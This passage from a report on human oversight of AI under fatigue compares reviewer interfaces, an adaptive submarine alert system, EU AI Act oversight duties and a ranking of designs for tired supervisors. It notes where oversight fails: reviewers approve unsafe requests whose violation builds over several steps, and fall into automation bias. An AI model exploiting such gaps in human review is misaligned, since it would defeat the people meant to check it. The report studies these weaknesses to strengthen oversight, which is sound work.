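Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when the prompt organised the same facts by consequence. The second reduction is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the consequence prompt was no better than the log, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

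Reviewers found the consequence prompt considerably more demanding than the short description and took about twice as long with it, at a rate of 55 minutes per 100 requests instead of 27. They also refused more harmless requests. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and reviewers behaved as they did in the test, they would stop about three more unsafe requests with the consequence prompt than with the short description, but would mistakenly refuse about 58 more harmless ones. With so few unsafe requests, reviewers would probably become less suspicious, which would change both numbers.

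Hossain and colleagues did not test tired people, and each session lasted only about 20 minutes. A clear statement of the consequence may help a supervisor who is too tired to work it out from a log. But she might rely on the statement without opening the evidence, and the experiment never showed participants an incorrect statement. She might also pay less attention to the statements as she gets used to them.

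### Automation that adjusts to the operator

Unlike the designs so far, an adaptive system would estimate how much the operator can handle at a given time and adjust what it sends her. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes one for submarines, where a technician who helps run the combat system would also review cybersecurity alerts. The system would estimate her load from the submarine's own records. More than 15 nearby vessels to track, for example, or three manoeuvres in the past hour would count as high load. When load was high, the AI would handle more alerts itself and show the technician only the riskiest. A separate measure would send her more alerts when outside communications made an attack more likely.

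Nobody has tested the system on a crew. Its central assumption is that these records predict how well people review alerts, which Conklin and colleagues describe as a hypothesis. They also warn that passing more work to the AI when the workload is high could train people to approve its decisions automatically. To counter this, they propose recording every alert the AI handles and regularly requiring a person to review a sample.

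Their estimate covers workload but not sleep. A technician who had slept three hours and was on a quiet, deep transit would appear to have plenty of capacity, so the system would send more alerts for review.

Sensors on the operator could detect sleepiness more directly, but their signals are ambiguous. Kayser and colleagues point out that people blink more when they are tired and also when a task demands less of them. Lapses of attention can come from lost sleep, heavy workload or boredom. An overloaded operator needs fewer decisions, but an adaptive system that mistook boredom for overload would take away what little work was keeping the operator alert. Kayser and colleagues suggest combining several physiological and behavioural measures.

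Handing more work to automation at night can also make that work harder to take back, as it was for the Berlin students who had used the more automated aid.

### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also be provided to users in a way that enables supervisors to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

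Awareness is a modest goal, since several rested students in the Berlin experiment accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid despite an explicit warning to verify its diagnoses. A company might meet this part of the article with a warning in the manual, although the broader duty to make oversight effective could require more.

Article 14 doesn't mention fatigue, shift length or the number of decisions a person may have to make. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could read "support" to include adequate staffing and rest, but the article mentions neither. Separate European working-time rules limit hours and require daily rest for most employees, whether or not they supervise AI. None of these laws links a supervisor's hours to the number of AI decisions she has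 to check, although the hospital trials suggest that this link matters.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list does not include ordinary software development, so Article 14 will not cover most coding agents.

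### Ranking the designs for exhausted supervisors

Only naps and shorter shifts have results from people who were short of sleep. The other four are ranked by how well they worked in people who had not been deliberately tired, and by how likely they are to still help exhausted people.

| Rank | Design | Evidence from tired people | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planned naps | Better vigilance and faster reactions in pilots and controllers | Little effect on a busier simulated task |
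| 2 | Shorter shifts | Fewer serious errors in one trial, more in a larger one | May fail if workload rises |
| 3 | Prompts organised by consequence | None | Benefit over a plain log is uncertain |
| 4 | Judgement-first prompts | None | Require the effort tired people try to avoid |
| 5 | Planted test items | No comparison with and without them | May measure inattention without curing it |
| 6 | Workload-adaptive automation | None for the submarine design | May misread the operator's condition |

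Naps are the first choice because they consistently improved alertness in three studies of people doing night work or long flights. The evidence on shorter shifts is more important in one respect, because the hospital trials counted serious mistakes in real work, but their results conflict. An employer that can add staff has good reason to try shorter shifts as well.

The third and fourth places could easily be swapped. Judgement-first prompts had a clearer effect in their experiment, but a consequence prompt leaves the reader less to work out, which should matter more at the end of a night shift. Planted items rank low as a remedy, but they would be the best way to test the other five because they show directly whether a tired supervisor catches what she should.
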